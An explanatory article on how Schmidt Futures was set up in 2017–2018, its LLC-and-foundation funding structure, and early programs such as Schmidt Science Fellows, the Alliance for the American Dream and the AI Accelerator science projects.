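# The founding of Schmidt Futures and its early philanthropic model

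## How Schmidt Futures was set up, January 2017 to April 2018

Schmidt Futures is an American philanthropic initiative that supports researchers, universities and social projects, and has also put money into companies. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and his wife Wendy Schmidt say it began in 2017. Its early work covered science, the use of technology in society, and what it called shared prosperity, meaning the incomes and prospects of the middle class and the poor. When it appeared in public in the spring of 2018, it described itself as a "venture facility for public benefit". A private company ran it, and it was not legally a charity or a foundation. A foundation with a different name supplied much of the charitable money.

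The couple had been giving for more than a decade by then. They created the Schmidt Family Foundation in 2006 to work on climate change, and in 2009 the Schmidt Ocean Institute, which lends a research ship to scientists for free. Schmidt Ocean Institute's 2019 release, *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment*, gives both dates. Their third charity, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Schmidt Fund), matters most here. It was a little-known foundation that already had substantial assets some years before the Schmidts had an organisation to direct it. Inside Philanthropy's *Risk Capital in Action* (2022) dates it to 2014, but its first tax return covers 2013, when it took in $279 million, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. The later date probably reflects the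 tax authority's ruling on its charitable status, which Granted AI, a grants database, places in 2014. The fund spent $3.1 million on charitable purposes in 2014 and $13.6 million in 2015, out of assets of a little over $300 million.

### From a hiring to a public name

On 19 January 2017 Eric Braverman announced on Twitter that he had joined the Schmidts. Braverman had been a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, where he co-founded the government practice, and had led the Clinton Foundation from 2013 to 2015. The couple's statement survives in an article by the fact-checking site Snopes about a false rumour that he had disappeared. They made him president of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Group, in charge of "all philanthropic and non-investment efforts", while Chuck Chai continued to run the investments at Hillspire, the family's investment group. This formally separated giving from investing,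 though Schmidt Futures would later do some of both.

On 12 October 2017, the couple and the Rhodes Trust, the Oxford charity behind the Rhodes Scholarships, launched Schmidt Science Fellows, a fellowship for new PhDs. *Eric And Wendy Schmidt Launch The Schmidt Science Fellows Program* (2017), now on Schmidt Futures' website, presented the fellowship as the first initiative in "a new effort" to advance scientific knowledge, transform society through technology and promote shared prosperity. It described the family foundation and the ocean institute as independent of this effort, which it did not name. The Rhodes Trust's own announcement named the Schmidt Fund as its partner. Charles Conn, then head of the trust, said that the two sides had been developing the fellowship for the past year. By his account, the work began in about October 2016, before Braverman arrived.

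On 21 December 2017, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that Eric Schmidt would step down as executive chairman in January 2018 and become a technical adviser. Nicas reported in *Schmidt to Step Down as Alphabet Executive Chairman* that he would also stay on the board. Schmidt said that science, technology and philanthropy had been taking up much of his time and that he planned to expand that work. Android Police (2017), which reprinted the company's press release, cited *The Wall Street Journal* as saying that people inside Alphabet had discussed the move for about a year. If so, the discussions began at roughly the time the couple hired Braverman. The two events look like parts of one plan, though neither announcement links them.

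The earliest firm public date for the name Schmidt Futures is the spring of 2018. The January 2017 statement, the October release and the Rhodes Trust's announcement do not use it. In April 2018 the trade publication Inside Philanthropy reported in *True Believer* that Schmidt Futures had appeared online "in the past month or so", which puts its public debut at about March. The article treated the fellowship as the organisation's first initiative. On 24 April, Ohio State University's *Schmidt Futures partners with Ohio State to launch the Alliance* (2018) announced a $1.5 million grant for ideas to strengthen the middle class. The name must have been in private use somewhat earlier, since Ohio State described a nationwide search that was already over, and Eric Schmidt recalled visiting Columbus, the university's home city, the previous December.

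Besides Inside Philanthropy's account, Schmidt Futures' description of itself suggests that the "new effort" in the October release was the same organization, under another label or none. The description, which Ohio State printed in April 2018, has the same three aims as the release, reordered and lightly reworded. It also includes the phrase "venture facility for public benefit", which the release lacks. The phrase borrows from finance, where venture capitalists back young companies knowing that many will fail, and a facility is a standing arrangement for supplying money. Schmidt Futures added that it would invest in "people, platforms, and partnerships" and that its methods would be "modern, fast, lean, and professional". The description left unsettled what kind of body it was, and outsiders later classified it differently. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, noted in 2023 that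 Bloomberg listed it as a venture capital firm.

### Who founded it

The couple's later accounts differ from the texts of 2018 on Wendy Schmidt's role. Ohio State's announcement described Schmidt Futures as "Founded by Eric Schmidt" and did not mention her. In an undated copy of an early self-description, kept by the database LittleSis, the organization called itself "Led by Eric Schmidt". Inside Philanthropy noticed the omission at the time and concluded that the new organization "appears to be mainly an Eric Schmidt project".

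By 2019 the wording had changed. In that year's release the Schmidts stated that they had both created Schmidt Futures in 2017, and the organisation's *Frequently asked questions* also names both as founders. According to a later Inside Philanthropy article, which LIFT Dane excerpted on its website, Eric Schmidt unveiled the organisation with his wife in 2017. That account conflicts with both the outlet's own reporting of April 2018 and the date of the public debut. Braverman's biography at the Milken Institute describes what he did for the Schmidts "prior to creating Schmidt Futures", which may imply that he was a founder too.

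Crediting both Schmidts has a basis, since both announced the "new effort" in October 2017 and both sat on the board of the foundation that financed much of it. In the 2018 texts, however, the newly opened organisation presented itself as Eric Schmidt's. The reason for the change is unclear. The decision to create the organisation and its first program date from 2017, while the public organisation, with a name and a website, dates from 2018.

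### A name, a company and a foundation

Futures Action Network, a limited liability company (LLC), operated Schmidt Futures as an initiative, in effect a trading name. Inside Philanthropy reported in its 2022 account of the couple's giving that Schmidt Futures was not a separate legal entity. An LLC is an ordinary form of private business that its owners can use to make grants, buy shares or fund politics. The money came from what Schmidt Futures called "a variety of Schmidt funding mechanisms", including the Schmidt Fund, a private foundation. A private foundation is a charity that usually has one donor or family behind it and must spend a minimum each year and publish its grants.

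The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), its US tax filing for the tax year 2021, shows most clearly how the parts fitted together. The foundation paid Futures Action Network $11,036,128 that year as a "grant advisor", far more than it paid any other contractor. The company and the foundation gave the same suite in Palo Alto as their address, and the foundation told applicants for two of its awards to write to Schmidt Futures there. In rough outline, therefore, the Schmidts gave shares or cash to the foundation, staff working under the name Schmidt Futures advised on where charitable grants should go, and the foundation then paid the recipients, and paid the company for the advice.

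The evidence for 2018 is thinner and suggests a slightly different arrangement. Filings collected by ProPublica show that the foundation itself paid Tom Kalil, a former White House science official, $283,250 that year. They list him as chief innovation officer, the post he held at Schmidt Futures, along with a strategy manager and a program manager. None of the three is on the 2019 list, where Braverman first appears, as a director paid $554,010. Most likely, the foundation employed some of the early staff directly and the company took over most of that role within a year or so. Braverman, the chief executive of Schmidt Futures, was an exception. In 2021 the foundation still paid him as a director working 40 hours a week.

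### What the company could do that a foundation could not

The two legal forms differ on five points that matter to a donor.

| | Private foundation | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly spending | About 5% of investment assets | None |
| Disclosure | Public return listing each grant | No public list of grants |
| Donor's tax deduction | On giving to the foundation | Only when money reaches a charity |
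| Investment for profit | Allowed, within limits | Allowed, as for any business |
| Political giving | Penalty taxes on campaign spending | Allowed under election law |

The 5% spending rule allows for several adjustments, and a foundation can meet a good part of it with salaries and fees. For 2021, the Schmidt Fund started with average assets of $1.27 billion and subtracted a 1.5% allowance for cash, leaving $1.25 billion. Five per cent of that was $62.6 million, which taxes and a small adjustment reduced to $61.2 million. The foundation counted $62.5 million towards this requirement, $1.3 million more than it needed. Only $35.7 million of this was grants. Another $24.5 million was operating and administrative cost, which counts as long as it serves the charitable purpose. An LLC has no minimum, so its owners may leave money in it for as long as they like, but they get no charitable deduction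 for doing so.

Foundations and LLCs differ less on investment than advocates of the LLC tend to suggest. Foundations routinely hold shares, and the Schmidt Fund had about $1.3 billion in them at the end of 2021. Foundations can also make program-related investments, which serve a charitable purpose and count towards the yearly minimum. The Schmidt Fund reported one for 2021, $55,866 in UP Fund, a partnership that pays for job training for people on low incomes. It also made grants to companies, including $1.1 million to Entos, a Los Angeles firm, for a chemistry platform for research and education. A foundation that makes such a grant has to follow up on how the company spends the money. It also cannot freely build up a large holding in a business or make risky investments that endanger its charitable purpose, whereas an LLC can do both and need not tell the public.

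The sharpest legal difference between the foundation and Futures Action Network was in political activity, though the difference may have been smaller in practice. The foundation answered "no" on its return to every question about campaigns, lobbying and political spending. Futures Action Network was free to spend on all of these, but that alone is not evidence that it did.

Being a company also limited what Schmidt Futures could do. Kalil said in a 2019 interview that for-profit companies cannot take part in a US government program that lets universities and nonprofits temporarily lend experts to federal agencies. *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a critical investigation by the Tech Transparency Project from December 2022, cites his remark and argues that Schmidt Futures got around this restriction by funding a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists, which could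 itself place people in government.

### One grant and one investment

In April 2018 Ohio State announced that Schmidt Futures had given it $1.5 million for the Alliance for the American Dream, a competition for ideas to raise local incomes. Schmidt Futures was not a legal entity, so another body must have paid. The Schmidt Fund's return for 2021 lists a later payment in the same program of $500,000 to the Ohio State University Foundation for the "Ideas Challenge - 2020", along with equal sums for Arizona State and Wisconsin. In that round, at least, the Schmidt Fund supplied the money while Schmidt Futures received the public credit. The fund probably paid the original $1.5 million too, although the 2021 return doesn't prove it. Its charitable spending in 2018 was $30.1 million, more than enough to cover the grant.

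An investment is much harder to trace than the $500,000 that went to Ohio State, for which anyone can look up the purpose and the recipient's address. StartupIntros, a commercial database of uncertain reliability, lists Schmidt Futures among the investors in WattBuy, an online marketplace for household electricity. It places the investment in WattBuy's $2 million seed round, the first substantial sale of shares in a young company, in July 2019. The listed co-investors include Kumar Garg, who was an executive at Schmidt Futures. The Tech Transparency Project also counts WattBuy among Eric Schmidt's investments. Schmidt Futures was a trading name and could not own shares, so the holder was presumably Futures Action Network or another Schmidt company. Neither source gives the size of the stake or identifies who would keep any profit.

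### The company it kept, and the objection about secrecy

When Schmidt Futures appeared, Inside Philanthropy asked, "Doesn't anybody ever start a foundation anymore?" It grouped the newcomer with three older organisations: the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, the Omidyar Network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, and Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective. All three combined grants with investment and other tools, such as gifts to advocacy groups that may lobby. By 2018 this was the usual approach in Silicon Valley philanthropy, and the Schmidts adopted it. Their version was unusual mainly in the number of layers between the organisation named in the announcement and the one that provided the money.

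The Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns against the influence of large technology companies, called Schmidt Futures a for-profit entity "designed to look like a charity" and complained that it did not have to disclose its grantees to the tax authority. Inside Philanthropy, a friendlier observer, also wrote that freedom from the transparency rules for nonprofits is part of the appeal of LLCs in general. Schmidt Futures answered on its website that a mix of charitable and non-charitable money gave it "the freedom to focus on sourcing the best projects".

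This is a reasonable case for mixed funding, since a team that finds a promising idea can support it at a university or a start-up without first working out which source of money it must use. But it does not adequately answer the objection, because the owners of an LLC can mix funding and still publish every grant and shareholding.

The silence matters more if a larger share of the money bypassed the foundation, and the critics overstate that share a little. Much of the money passed through the Schmidt Fund, whose public returns show charitable spending of $30.1 million in 2018 and $68.6 million in 2019. But the returns don't include a total for Schmidt Futures as a whole, and the foundation and the company were not its only channels. When the couple announced $15.3 million for a program at Yale in December 2021, they made the gift "through Schmidt Futures", and the money came from an account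 at the Schwab Charitable Fund, a separate charity that holds donors' money and pays it out on their advice.

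## The first programs, 2017 to 2020

In the spring of 2018, Schmidt Futures put up a website listing three program areas, which matched the aims the Schmidts had announced the previous October. Under scientific knowledge, it paid for research and the training of scientists, and under technology and society, it looked for uses of computing in fields such as education and employment. The third area was shared prosperity, which Inside Philanthropy thought a less expected choice for Eric Schmidt. The organisation still had the same three areas in January 2020, when its chief scientist, Stuart Feldman (2020), presented them to a board of the US National Academies, with talent added as a theme running across them.

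The early programs differed more in how they chose whom to support than in their subjects. Schmidt Science Fellows picked promising people and paid them to move to a different field. The Alliance for the American Dream set a numerical target for family incomes and held a contest for ideas that might meet it.

### Schmidt Science Fellows

The fellowship takes people who have just finished a PhD in the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics or computing. Universities nominate the candidates. Each fellow in the early classes received $100,000 and spent most of a year in a leading laboratory outside their PhD field. The requirement to change fields was unusual. A young scientist who does so has no record in the new field, and Inside Philanthropy noted that grants for work across disciplines are harder to find.

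Some fellows moved far from their original fields. In the 2019 class of Schmidt Science Fellows, Gladys Ngetich, an aerospace engineer who had worked on cooling jet engines, moved to using satellite data for sustainable development. Daniel Raudabaugh, who had studied fungi at the bottom of bogs and streams, planned to learn toxicology. Fellows also trained as a group. The first class had five weeks of courses and workshops, starting in Oxford in July 2018, according to the program. The second had four "Global Meetings" in different cities, and each fellow had a senior scientist as a mentor.

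The Schmidts committed at least $25 million for the first three years, as the start of a $100 million effort over "the next decade and beyond". Stipends for the 14 fellows of 2018 and the 20 of 2019 came to $3.4 million, and a third class of 30 would have brought the total to only $6.4 million. The rest of the $25 million presumably went on meetings, mentoring, staff and research costs, which the program also covered.

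Schmidt Science Fellows grew more slowly than its founders had planned. At the launch in October 2017, Schmidt Futures expected a first class of 10 to 15 fellows and "ultimately" 35 to 50 a year. The first class fell within the range. By the spring of 2022 the program had 84 fellows, according to Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022), so the classes of 2020 and 2021 averaged 25. The program announced 32 more fellows in 2026, bringing the total to 241 in nine classes. The five most recent classes averaged about 31, still below the planned minimum of 35, though the plan set no date for reaching that size.

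It is hard to tell how much difference the money made to the people who received it. The 2022 fact sheet lists successes from the first class. Peyton Greenside co-founded BigHat Biosciences, which designs antibody drugs, and Fahim Farzadfard co-founded two start-ups that together raised more than $7 million. But leading universities had nominated the fellows because they were exceptional, and many of them would have done well anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with candidates who narrowly missed selection, but the fact sheet includes no such comparison.

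A smaller and narrower program, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Postdoctoral Award for Women in Mathematical and Computing Sciences, pays Israeli women to take research posts abroad, in the hope that more of them will later join the faculties of Israeli universities. Technion's *The competitive Schmidt post-doctoral award* advertised grants of $50,000 in 2020. A later call for applications, *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Postdoctoral Award for Women* (2022), offered $60,000 and described the award as entering its ninth year. By that count, the award is older than Schmidt Futures, which must have taken it over from the couple's earlier giving.

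### The Alliance for the American Dream

For the Alliance, Schmidt Futures asked four public universities (Arizona State, Ohio State, Utah and Wisconsin–Madison) to find ideas that would raise the net income of 10,000 local households by 10% by 2020. Because the target was net income, an idea could count by cutting the cost of housing, transport or food as well as by raising pay. *American Dream*, a 2019 Inside Philanthropy article that Schmidt reposted on his own site, reports that Cassie Crockett, who led the project, said each place had a strong research university and a record of local partnerships.

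Wisconsin, like Ohio State, received $1.5 million to run its part of the contest. *Schmidt Futures awards UW-Madison $1.5 million to forge new pathways*, from the Institute for Research on Poverty, describes the plan. Researchers would first hold community forums and analyse data on the local economy. At least ten ideas, each a collaboration between campus and community, would then get money to become full proposals. A board of people from the university and the community would send the best three to Schmidt Futures by December 2018, to compete with the finalists from the other universities.

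The four universities drew about 300 applications between them. Schmidt Futures had prepared to put $1 million into a single winner, but in June 2019 it chose five teams and committed $3 million (Schmidt Futures, 2019).

| Team | State | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT Dane (joint first) | Wisconsin | Free legal help with problems that keep people out of work, such as suspended driving licences |
| Project Benjamin (joint first) | Arizona | A chatbot that helps school-leavers apply for student aid |
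| Coal Country Strike Team | Utah | Economic renewal in two declining coal counties |
| Power of Home | Ohio | Advice and finance for new homeowners |
| We Care for Dane Kids | Wisconsin | Better and cheaper childcare |

The two teams that tied for first place won $1 million each, subject to contract. We Care for Dane Kids won $300,000, and both Wisconsin teams won another $100,000 as the audience's choice, according to the Wisconsin Technology Council.

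Dividing a million dollars among 10,000 households would give each $100, which was nowhere near the target. A winning idea therefore had to attract other funds or keep saving people money long after the grant was spent. Power of Home had made a start by raising $1.6 million by the second round, according to Ohio State News' *Ohio State leading community effort to keep the American dream alive*.

That round ended in September 2020, when Schmidt Futures committed at least another $3 million to five more teams. Connect Rx, a plan to link health care and social services around Madison, came first and won $1 million. Schwei reported in *UW–Madison Teams Top National Competition to Help Middle Class* that Opportunity Calculator, also from Wisconsin, won $500,000 for a tool that would show workers how a new job or training course would change their net income. If each of the four universities received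 $1.5 million to run the two rounds, the search for ideas cost about as much as the prizes.

### What happened to the income target

The deadline of 2020 was never realistic for the first winners. Schmidt Futures chose them in June 2019, which left 18 months. The Arizona team planned to introduce its chatbot that August, so the first students to use it for a full school year would not start college until the autumn of 2020. For the second round, the universities moved the date to 2022. The new round needed a later date, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding a failure. But Schwei then gave the target without a date in an account of the 2020 final, and in the 2022 fact sheet Schmidt Futures described both rounds as having aimed at a 10% rise "in three years", without stating when that period began or ended.

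Apparently no one has published a measurement of whether 10,000 households in any of the four places became 10% better off. In 2022 the fact sheet's evidence for the Alliance's impact was a figure about student-aid forms.

The figure came from Project Benjamin, by then called Ask Benji. American students who want federal help with college costs must complete the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), and many who would qualify for aid never do. In 2019, only 45% of Arizona's final-year students were completing it, which ranked the state 49th in the country. Benji answered questions about the form by text message at any hour and sent reminders about deadlines and events. ASU News' *Arizona community team wins first place in Alliance for the American Dream* (2019) linked the project directly to family incomes: the average federal aid award was nearly $9,900 a year, so the project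 was "poised to exceed" the target.

Aid does not leave the family with $9,900 more to spend, because it pays for college, which the student might not otherwise have attended. The project can also take credit only for the extra students who completed the form because of Benji, not for those who would have completed it without a chatbot.

In May 2021 the project's partners published an apparent answer in a press release, Ask Benji (2021). They reported that 60% of students in the class of 2020 who received Benji's messages completed the form, compared with 46% statewide. Schmidt Futures repeated the 14-point gap in its fact sheet. The statewide figure is about right, since DeBaun (2020), in *Chatbots, Hotlines, Career Quizzes Among Grand Canyon State’s Student Supports*, put Arizona's rate at about 47% by the end of August 2020, but comparing the two groups is itself a problem.

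Some students texted Benji on their own initiative, and they were probably already thinking about financial aid. Others attended schools in 21 partner districts, which enrolled them automatically, according to Helios Education Foundation's *Project Benjamin Opens Dialogue About FAFSA*. Automatic enrolment removes much of the bias within a school, since keen and indifferent students get the same messages. But the districts had chosen to take part, and some were already working hard to raise FAFSA completion. Mesa and Phoenix Union had run successful programs of personal help with the form before the chatbot existed, and Mesa had won $100,000 in a national challenge to raise completion. Their students might well have beaten the state average without the chatbot.

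The 60% figure itself may also be too high. In Benji's first year, students told the chatbot whether they had finished the form. According to DeBaun, the system did not receive official records for each student until the following year. If the figure is based on students' own reports, it could leave out many who ignored the question, and they were probably less likely than others to have applied.

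The state average, however, included Benji's own students, so the gap between them and everyone else must have been somewhat wider than 14 points.

Even on generous assumptions, Benji would have fallen well short of the income target of 10,000 households. Schmidt Futures reported reaching a little over 30,000 students during the first grant. If Benji had caused the whole 14-point gap among all of them, it would have produced about 4,200 extra applications, or 6,000 if the gap were 20 points. Not every application leads to an award or a place at college.

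The Arizona project could have run a better test cheaply by sending the reminders to a random half of the students in each school and comparing completion in official records, or by comparing partner districts with similar ones before and after they joined. Researchers working on a similar chatbot in Washington State had not run a rigorous evaluation either. MDRC's *Optimizing Texting Technology through Engagement Research with Students (OTTERS) Project* says they planned to seek funding for one only after improving the chatbot.

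None of this means that Benji failed. Text reminders are cheap, and the Arizona Department of Education (2021) reported that fewer than 10% of users opted out of them. The state missed its 2020 goal of 52% completion, which ASU News' *ASU helps answer high schoolers' top FAFSA questions* (2020) had reported in January, but the pandemic closed schools two months later. The best evidence in the project's favour is that Arizona's education department gave it $1.5 million of federal pandemic relief in 2021 to reach all of the state's roughly 70,000 final-year students. Education Forward Arizona, one of the groups behind the project, later counted 165,000 students helped since 2019. Schmidt Futures hoped that its early bets would lead to this kind of result, in which a government takes over after a small private grant. The state's funding is evidence that officials found the chatbot useful, but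 much weaker evidence of its effect on family incomes.

### Wages, labour law and local fixes

*American Dream* raised a broader doubt about the contest. It argued that the American middle class grew after the Second World War largely because unions and labour law turned insecure, badly paid jobs into good ones, and that help with skills or paperwork does little for people whose jobs still pay badly. Its example was Utah, where nearly a quarter of jobs were low-wage and the minimum wage was still $7.25 an hour, the federal floor that Congress had set a decade earlier. It added that local efforts to nurture businesses and retrain workers have a mixed record because larger economic forces easily undo them.

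The objection carries weight here because the contest allowed policy proposals. In June 2018 JFF (2018), a jobs and training nonprofit that partnered with Schmidt Futures, described the Alliance as seeking "policy ideas or startup concepts". Nearly all the winners were services, platforms or local partnerships. The contest's design partly explains this, since a county team with $1 million and 18 months could build a website but could not change a state's minimum wage.

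The same article also argued for the Alliance's approach, on the grounds that local agencies, charities and employers are often badly organised and people lose money as a result. LIFT Dane is a good illustration. A worker who loses a driving licence over an unpaid fine may also lose their job, and a lawyer can sometimes fix that when a higher minimum wage cannot. Such fixes are worthwhile, but each helps only the people with that particular problem, and a promise about 10,000 households invites comparison with measures that reach everyone.

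Schmidt Futures later moved some way towards its critics. In April 2020 it joined the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and others in putting up $7 million to start the Families and Workers Fund. The fund gave emergency help during the pandemic, and its concerns included workers' rights. Inside Philanthropy noted that Schmidt had not always been so keen on workers' rights.

### The wage challenge and Tom Kalil's moonshots

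Schmidt Futures also funded a national counterpart to the Alliance, JFF's $1 Billion Wage Gain Challenge. The contest sought ideas to raise the yearly pay of at least 100,000 workers by $10,000 or more each by 2021, for a total of at least $1 billion. It drew more than 90 entries, according to World Education's *Cell-Ed Works wins the $1 Billion Wage Gain Challenge with mobile-first solution* (2019). In April 2019, before anyone's pay had risen, JFF (2019) named two winners based on their plans: Cell-Ed Works, which offered low-paid workers training, career coaching and job placement by phone, and EMPath, a mentoring program.

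Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer, explained the thinking behind such targets in an interview, *Schmidt Futures' formula to identify moonshots for global development* (Cheney, 2019). He used the word "moonshot", after President Kennedy's promise to land an astronaut on the moon, for a goal that is very ambitious but achievable. Teleportation, he said, is ambitious enough but not achievable. A moonshot also has to address an important problem and have "a clear goal and a clear finish line". It helps to have an answer to "why now?", such as a new technology or a cheaper business model that has recently made the goal possible.

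He did not want all giving to work this way. A pension fund might put 5% of its money into venture capital and keep much of the rest in safer investments, and he thought donors should likewise keep funding methods that careful trials had shown to work. Schmidt Futures also paid the American Association for the Advancement of Science to produce a *Moonshot Catalog* of goals that other donors might take up. With the Moore Foundation, it backed work on cheap scientific tools, including that of Manu Prakash, a Stanford researcher who had developed a $3 microscope. Kalil argued that people who own such tools can solve local problems that outside experts have never heard of.

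The Alliance and the wage challenge were well-formed moonshots by his tests, since each had an important problem, a numerical target and a deadline. But a target is only useful if someone checks whether it was met, and it seems that nobody did this for the Alliance. The microscope is easy to judge by whether it works and costs $3.

### Where the money went in 2019

The Schmidt Fund's tax return for 2019 gives some idea of how much money went to different kinds of program. The fund gave away $59.4 million that year, and Inside Philanthropy named three main recipients. The Rhodes Trust, which ran the science fellowship with Schmidt Futures, received $30 million, just over half the total. The University of Chicago received $1.35 million, and the National Center for Higher Education Management Systems received $1.25 million.

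The $30 million is more than the Schmidts had promised the fellowship for its first three years, so it may have covered several years or included money for Rise, the program for teenagers that the couple announced with the same partner in 2019. Either way, it went to an organisation whose work is selecting promising young people, and it was ten times the total of the Alliance's prizes for the year.

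Schmidt Futures had other funding sources besides the fund, so these proportions may not hold for its giving as a whole. They do match Inside Philanthropy's 2022 impression, based on public information, that shared prosperity was a relatively small part of what the couple funded.

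## Artificial intelligence among the first priorities, 2018 to 2022

Schmidt Futures' first website listed three program areas, and artificial intelligence was a method for pursuing them rather than an area of its own. Inside Philanthropy reported in April 2018 that the organisation's science goals included supporting "a new scientific paradigm based on data science and machine learning". Its work on education and labour was also to rely on AI and data science, while for shared prosperity it looked to technological innovation more generally.

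The first class of science fellows fits this picture loosely. Inside Philanthropy counted at least half of the 14 as relying on computation, data or machine learning, but it did not count machine learning separately, and much ordinary research involves computation. Other rich donors shared this interest. The Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute, for example, was already pairing computer science with biology, astronomy and quantum physics.

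### The gift to MIT

The clearest early gift for research on AI itself went to the MIT Intelligence Quest, which the university announced in February 2018. The Quest had two halves, the Core, which was to study human and machine intelligence together and produce new machine-learning algorithms, and the Bridge, which was to give researchers in every department AI tools, data, training and specialised hardware. The Schmidts' money was unrestricted, so MIT could spend it on staff, computing, small research grants or meetings, according to MIT News' *Eric Schmidt provides support to MIT Intelligence Quest*.

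The amount of the gift is unknown, as neither MIT nor Inside Philanthropy gave a figure. MIT thanked Eric and Wendy Schmidt for the gift, while Inside Philanthropy listed it as a grant from Schmidt Futures. Eric Schmidt also advised the Quest as part of his new one-year role as an MIT innovation fellow, according to *Former Google exec Eric Schmidt named MIT innovation fellow* (2018).

### The AI Accelerator

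Schmidt Futures pursued its "new scientific paradigm" most directly through a program called the AI Accelerator. Thomas (2019) described the program in *Private Funder Backs Academies Study to Spur AI-Driven Science* after speaking to Stuart Feldman, the organisation's chief scientist. Feldman used "AI" broadly, to cover machine learning, pattern matching, simulation and Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing the next trial when trials are expensive. He thought that anyone analysing images without machine learning was already "doing it wrong". He was more interested in the leading scientists who also used these methods to guide an experiment's overall plan.

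In a steered study, software analyses each result as it arrives and uses it to choose what to do next, whereas in a conventional study, a team designs and runs a set of experiments before analysing the results.

Suppose a laboratory wants a stronger alloy, and its best so far has a strength of 100. A statistical model predicts 101 for alloy A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 98 for alloy B, with a standard deviation of 10. A common rule in Bayesian optimisation scores each candidate by its expected improvement, the average of max(strength − 100, 0) over the model's range of predictions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, A scores about 1.1 and B about 3.1, because B has a fair chance of being much stronger. The laboratory therefore makes B next, despite its lower predicted strength, then adds the result to the model and scores the remaining candidates again.

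Feldman said that a university laboratory working this way might out-produce an industrial one that used older, more manual methods. His impression came from examples he had seen, and he gave no measurements. By September 2019 Schmidt Futures was funding six such projects across the sciences.

### Clouds in climate models

Tapio Schneider of Caltech led a project on how climate models represent clouds, one of their main weaknesses. A global model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are typically tens of kilometres wide, and many clouds are far smaller. Using smaller boxes quickly requires too much computing. Halving their width multiplies the computing by about eight, because there are four times as many columns of air and the model must take time steps half as long. Going from 100 kilometres to 100 metres would take roughly a billion times as much computing.

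Modellers therefore represent clouds with simplified formulas that have adjustable numbers for things like how quickly rising air mixes with its surroundings. Computers can run detailed cloud simulations for small patches of the atmosphere, and Schneider's project used AI to develop and test ways to include the results in a global model.

In the Bayesian version of this approach, researchers start with a range of plausible values for the adjustable numbers, θ, and update it using data, y, from detailed simulations or observations:

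p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ)

The left side is the probability of each setting given the data. On the right, p(θ) is the setting's probability before the data are considered, and p(y | θ) measures how well the model reproduces the data with that setting. The result is a range of settings with probabilities, so a forecast can include a margin of error that reflects uncertainty about the settings. However, each new setting requires another run of the model, and standard methods may need many thousands of runs. A common solution is to run the full model a few hundred times, train a fast statistical approximation on the results, and use the approximation for the rest.

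In its 2022 fact sheet, Schmidt Futures reported that the climate work had made Bayesian learning 1,000 times faster, led to more than 75 scientific publications and delivered the first climate model that "automatically learns from diverse data". A thousandfold gain is plausible if a fast approximation of the model replaces most of the full runs, but the fact sheet does not name its baseline method. It lists these results under the Virtual Earth System Research Institute (VESRI), a broader climate program, so some of the papers probably came from other teams.

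Faster tuning does not by itself make a forecast better. A convincing test would compare the tuned model with older models at predicting clouds in places or periods left out of the tuning. The fact sheet includes no results from such a test.

The climate work continued to grow. In 2021 the Schmidt Fund paid France's national research centre $2.7 million for a VESRI project on sea ice. Schmidt Sciences, the charity that later took over the science programs, announced in July 2026 that a five-year research effort had reshaped climate modelling. The effort was probably VESRI, and the claim is the funder's own assessment. In August Schmidt Sciences granted another $26 million to researchers applying climate models to practical decisions. Its *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* lists both announcements.

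### Exposure times on the Subaru Telescope

A group at Princeton and Johns Hopkins worked on a scheduling problem for the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii. Its Prime Focus Spectrograph, still under development in 2019, splits the light of stars and galaxies into colours, which astronomers can use to work out the objects' distance, motion and composition. The instrument has 2,400 fibres, and each can point at a different target for a different length of time. Thomas explains that the group had to decide when a fibre should move from one target to another.

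For faint objects, most of the noise comes from the glow of the night sky, and the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of the exposure time. Four hours on one galaxy therefore give a spectrum twice as clear as one hour would, but the same time could cover four galaxies for an hour each. One hour may be enough to measure a galaxy's distance, while a study of its chemical composition may need all four.

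In a simplified form, the task is to choose a time tᵢ for each target so as to maximise

w₁u₁(t₁) + w₂u₂(t₂) + …

without exceeding the total fibre time available. Here uᵢ is how much astronomers learn from target i, and wᵢ is how much that knowledge matters to them. If each extra minute on a target teaches less than the one before, the best plan shares out the time until one more minute would be worth the same on every target observed. The real problem is harder, because a fibre can reach only part of the field of view and the value of continuing depends on what the exposure has already shown. If a galaxy's distance is clear after 40 minutes, for instance, the fibre can move on early.

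Astronomers have to agree on the weights themselves before software can work out the times. A better algorithm will not end the "squabbles" Feldman noted among observers who each want a share of the instrument.

The work was still producing results more than six years later. Schmidt Sciences lists a preprint from December 2025 under the heading "Subaru PFS Optimization". It is unclear whether the method has changed how the telescope observes, or how much more astronomers have learned as a result.

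### The other four projects

Schmidt Futures does not seem to have published a list of the original six. In 2022 it named brain structure, climate science and the discovery of new chemicals among the subjects the Accelerator supported. Brain structure and chemistry were therefore probably the subjects of two of the other four, unless those projects joined after 2019. The remaining two are unidentified.

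The Schmidt Fund's tax return for 2021 lists some grants that may have been part of the Accelerator, though none is identified that way. Besides the grant to the chemistry company Entos, the fund approved $1 million for the University of Glasgow to establish "chemputation" as an open standard. Chemputation means writing chemical recipes as computer code that a robot can carry out, which is close to Feldman's idea of an automated experiment. The fund also paid the University of Montreal $211,500 for work on machine learning and gravitational lensing, the bending of light by massive objects.

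### The National Academies study

Feldman wanted public agencies to take up the idea. He complained that federal programs such as the National Science Foundation's "Harnessing the Data Revolution" still focused on analysing large amounts of data, when letting AI use the data to steer experiments would bring greater benefits. Schmidt Futures therefore sponsored a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study began in August 2019 under Daniel Atkins of the University of Michigan.

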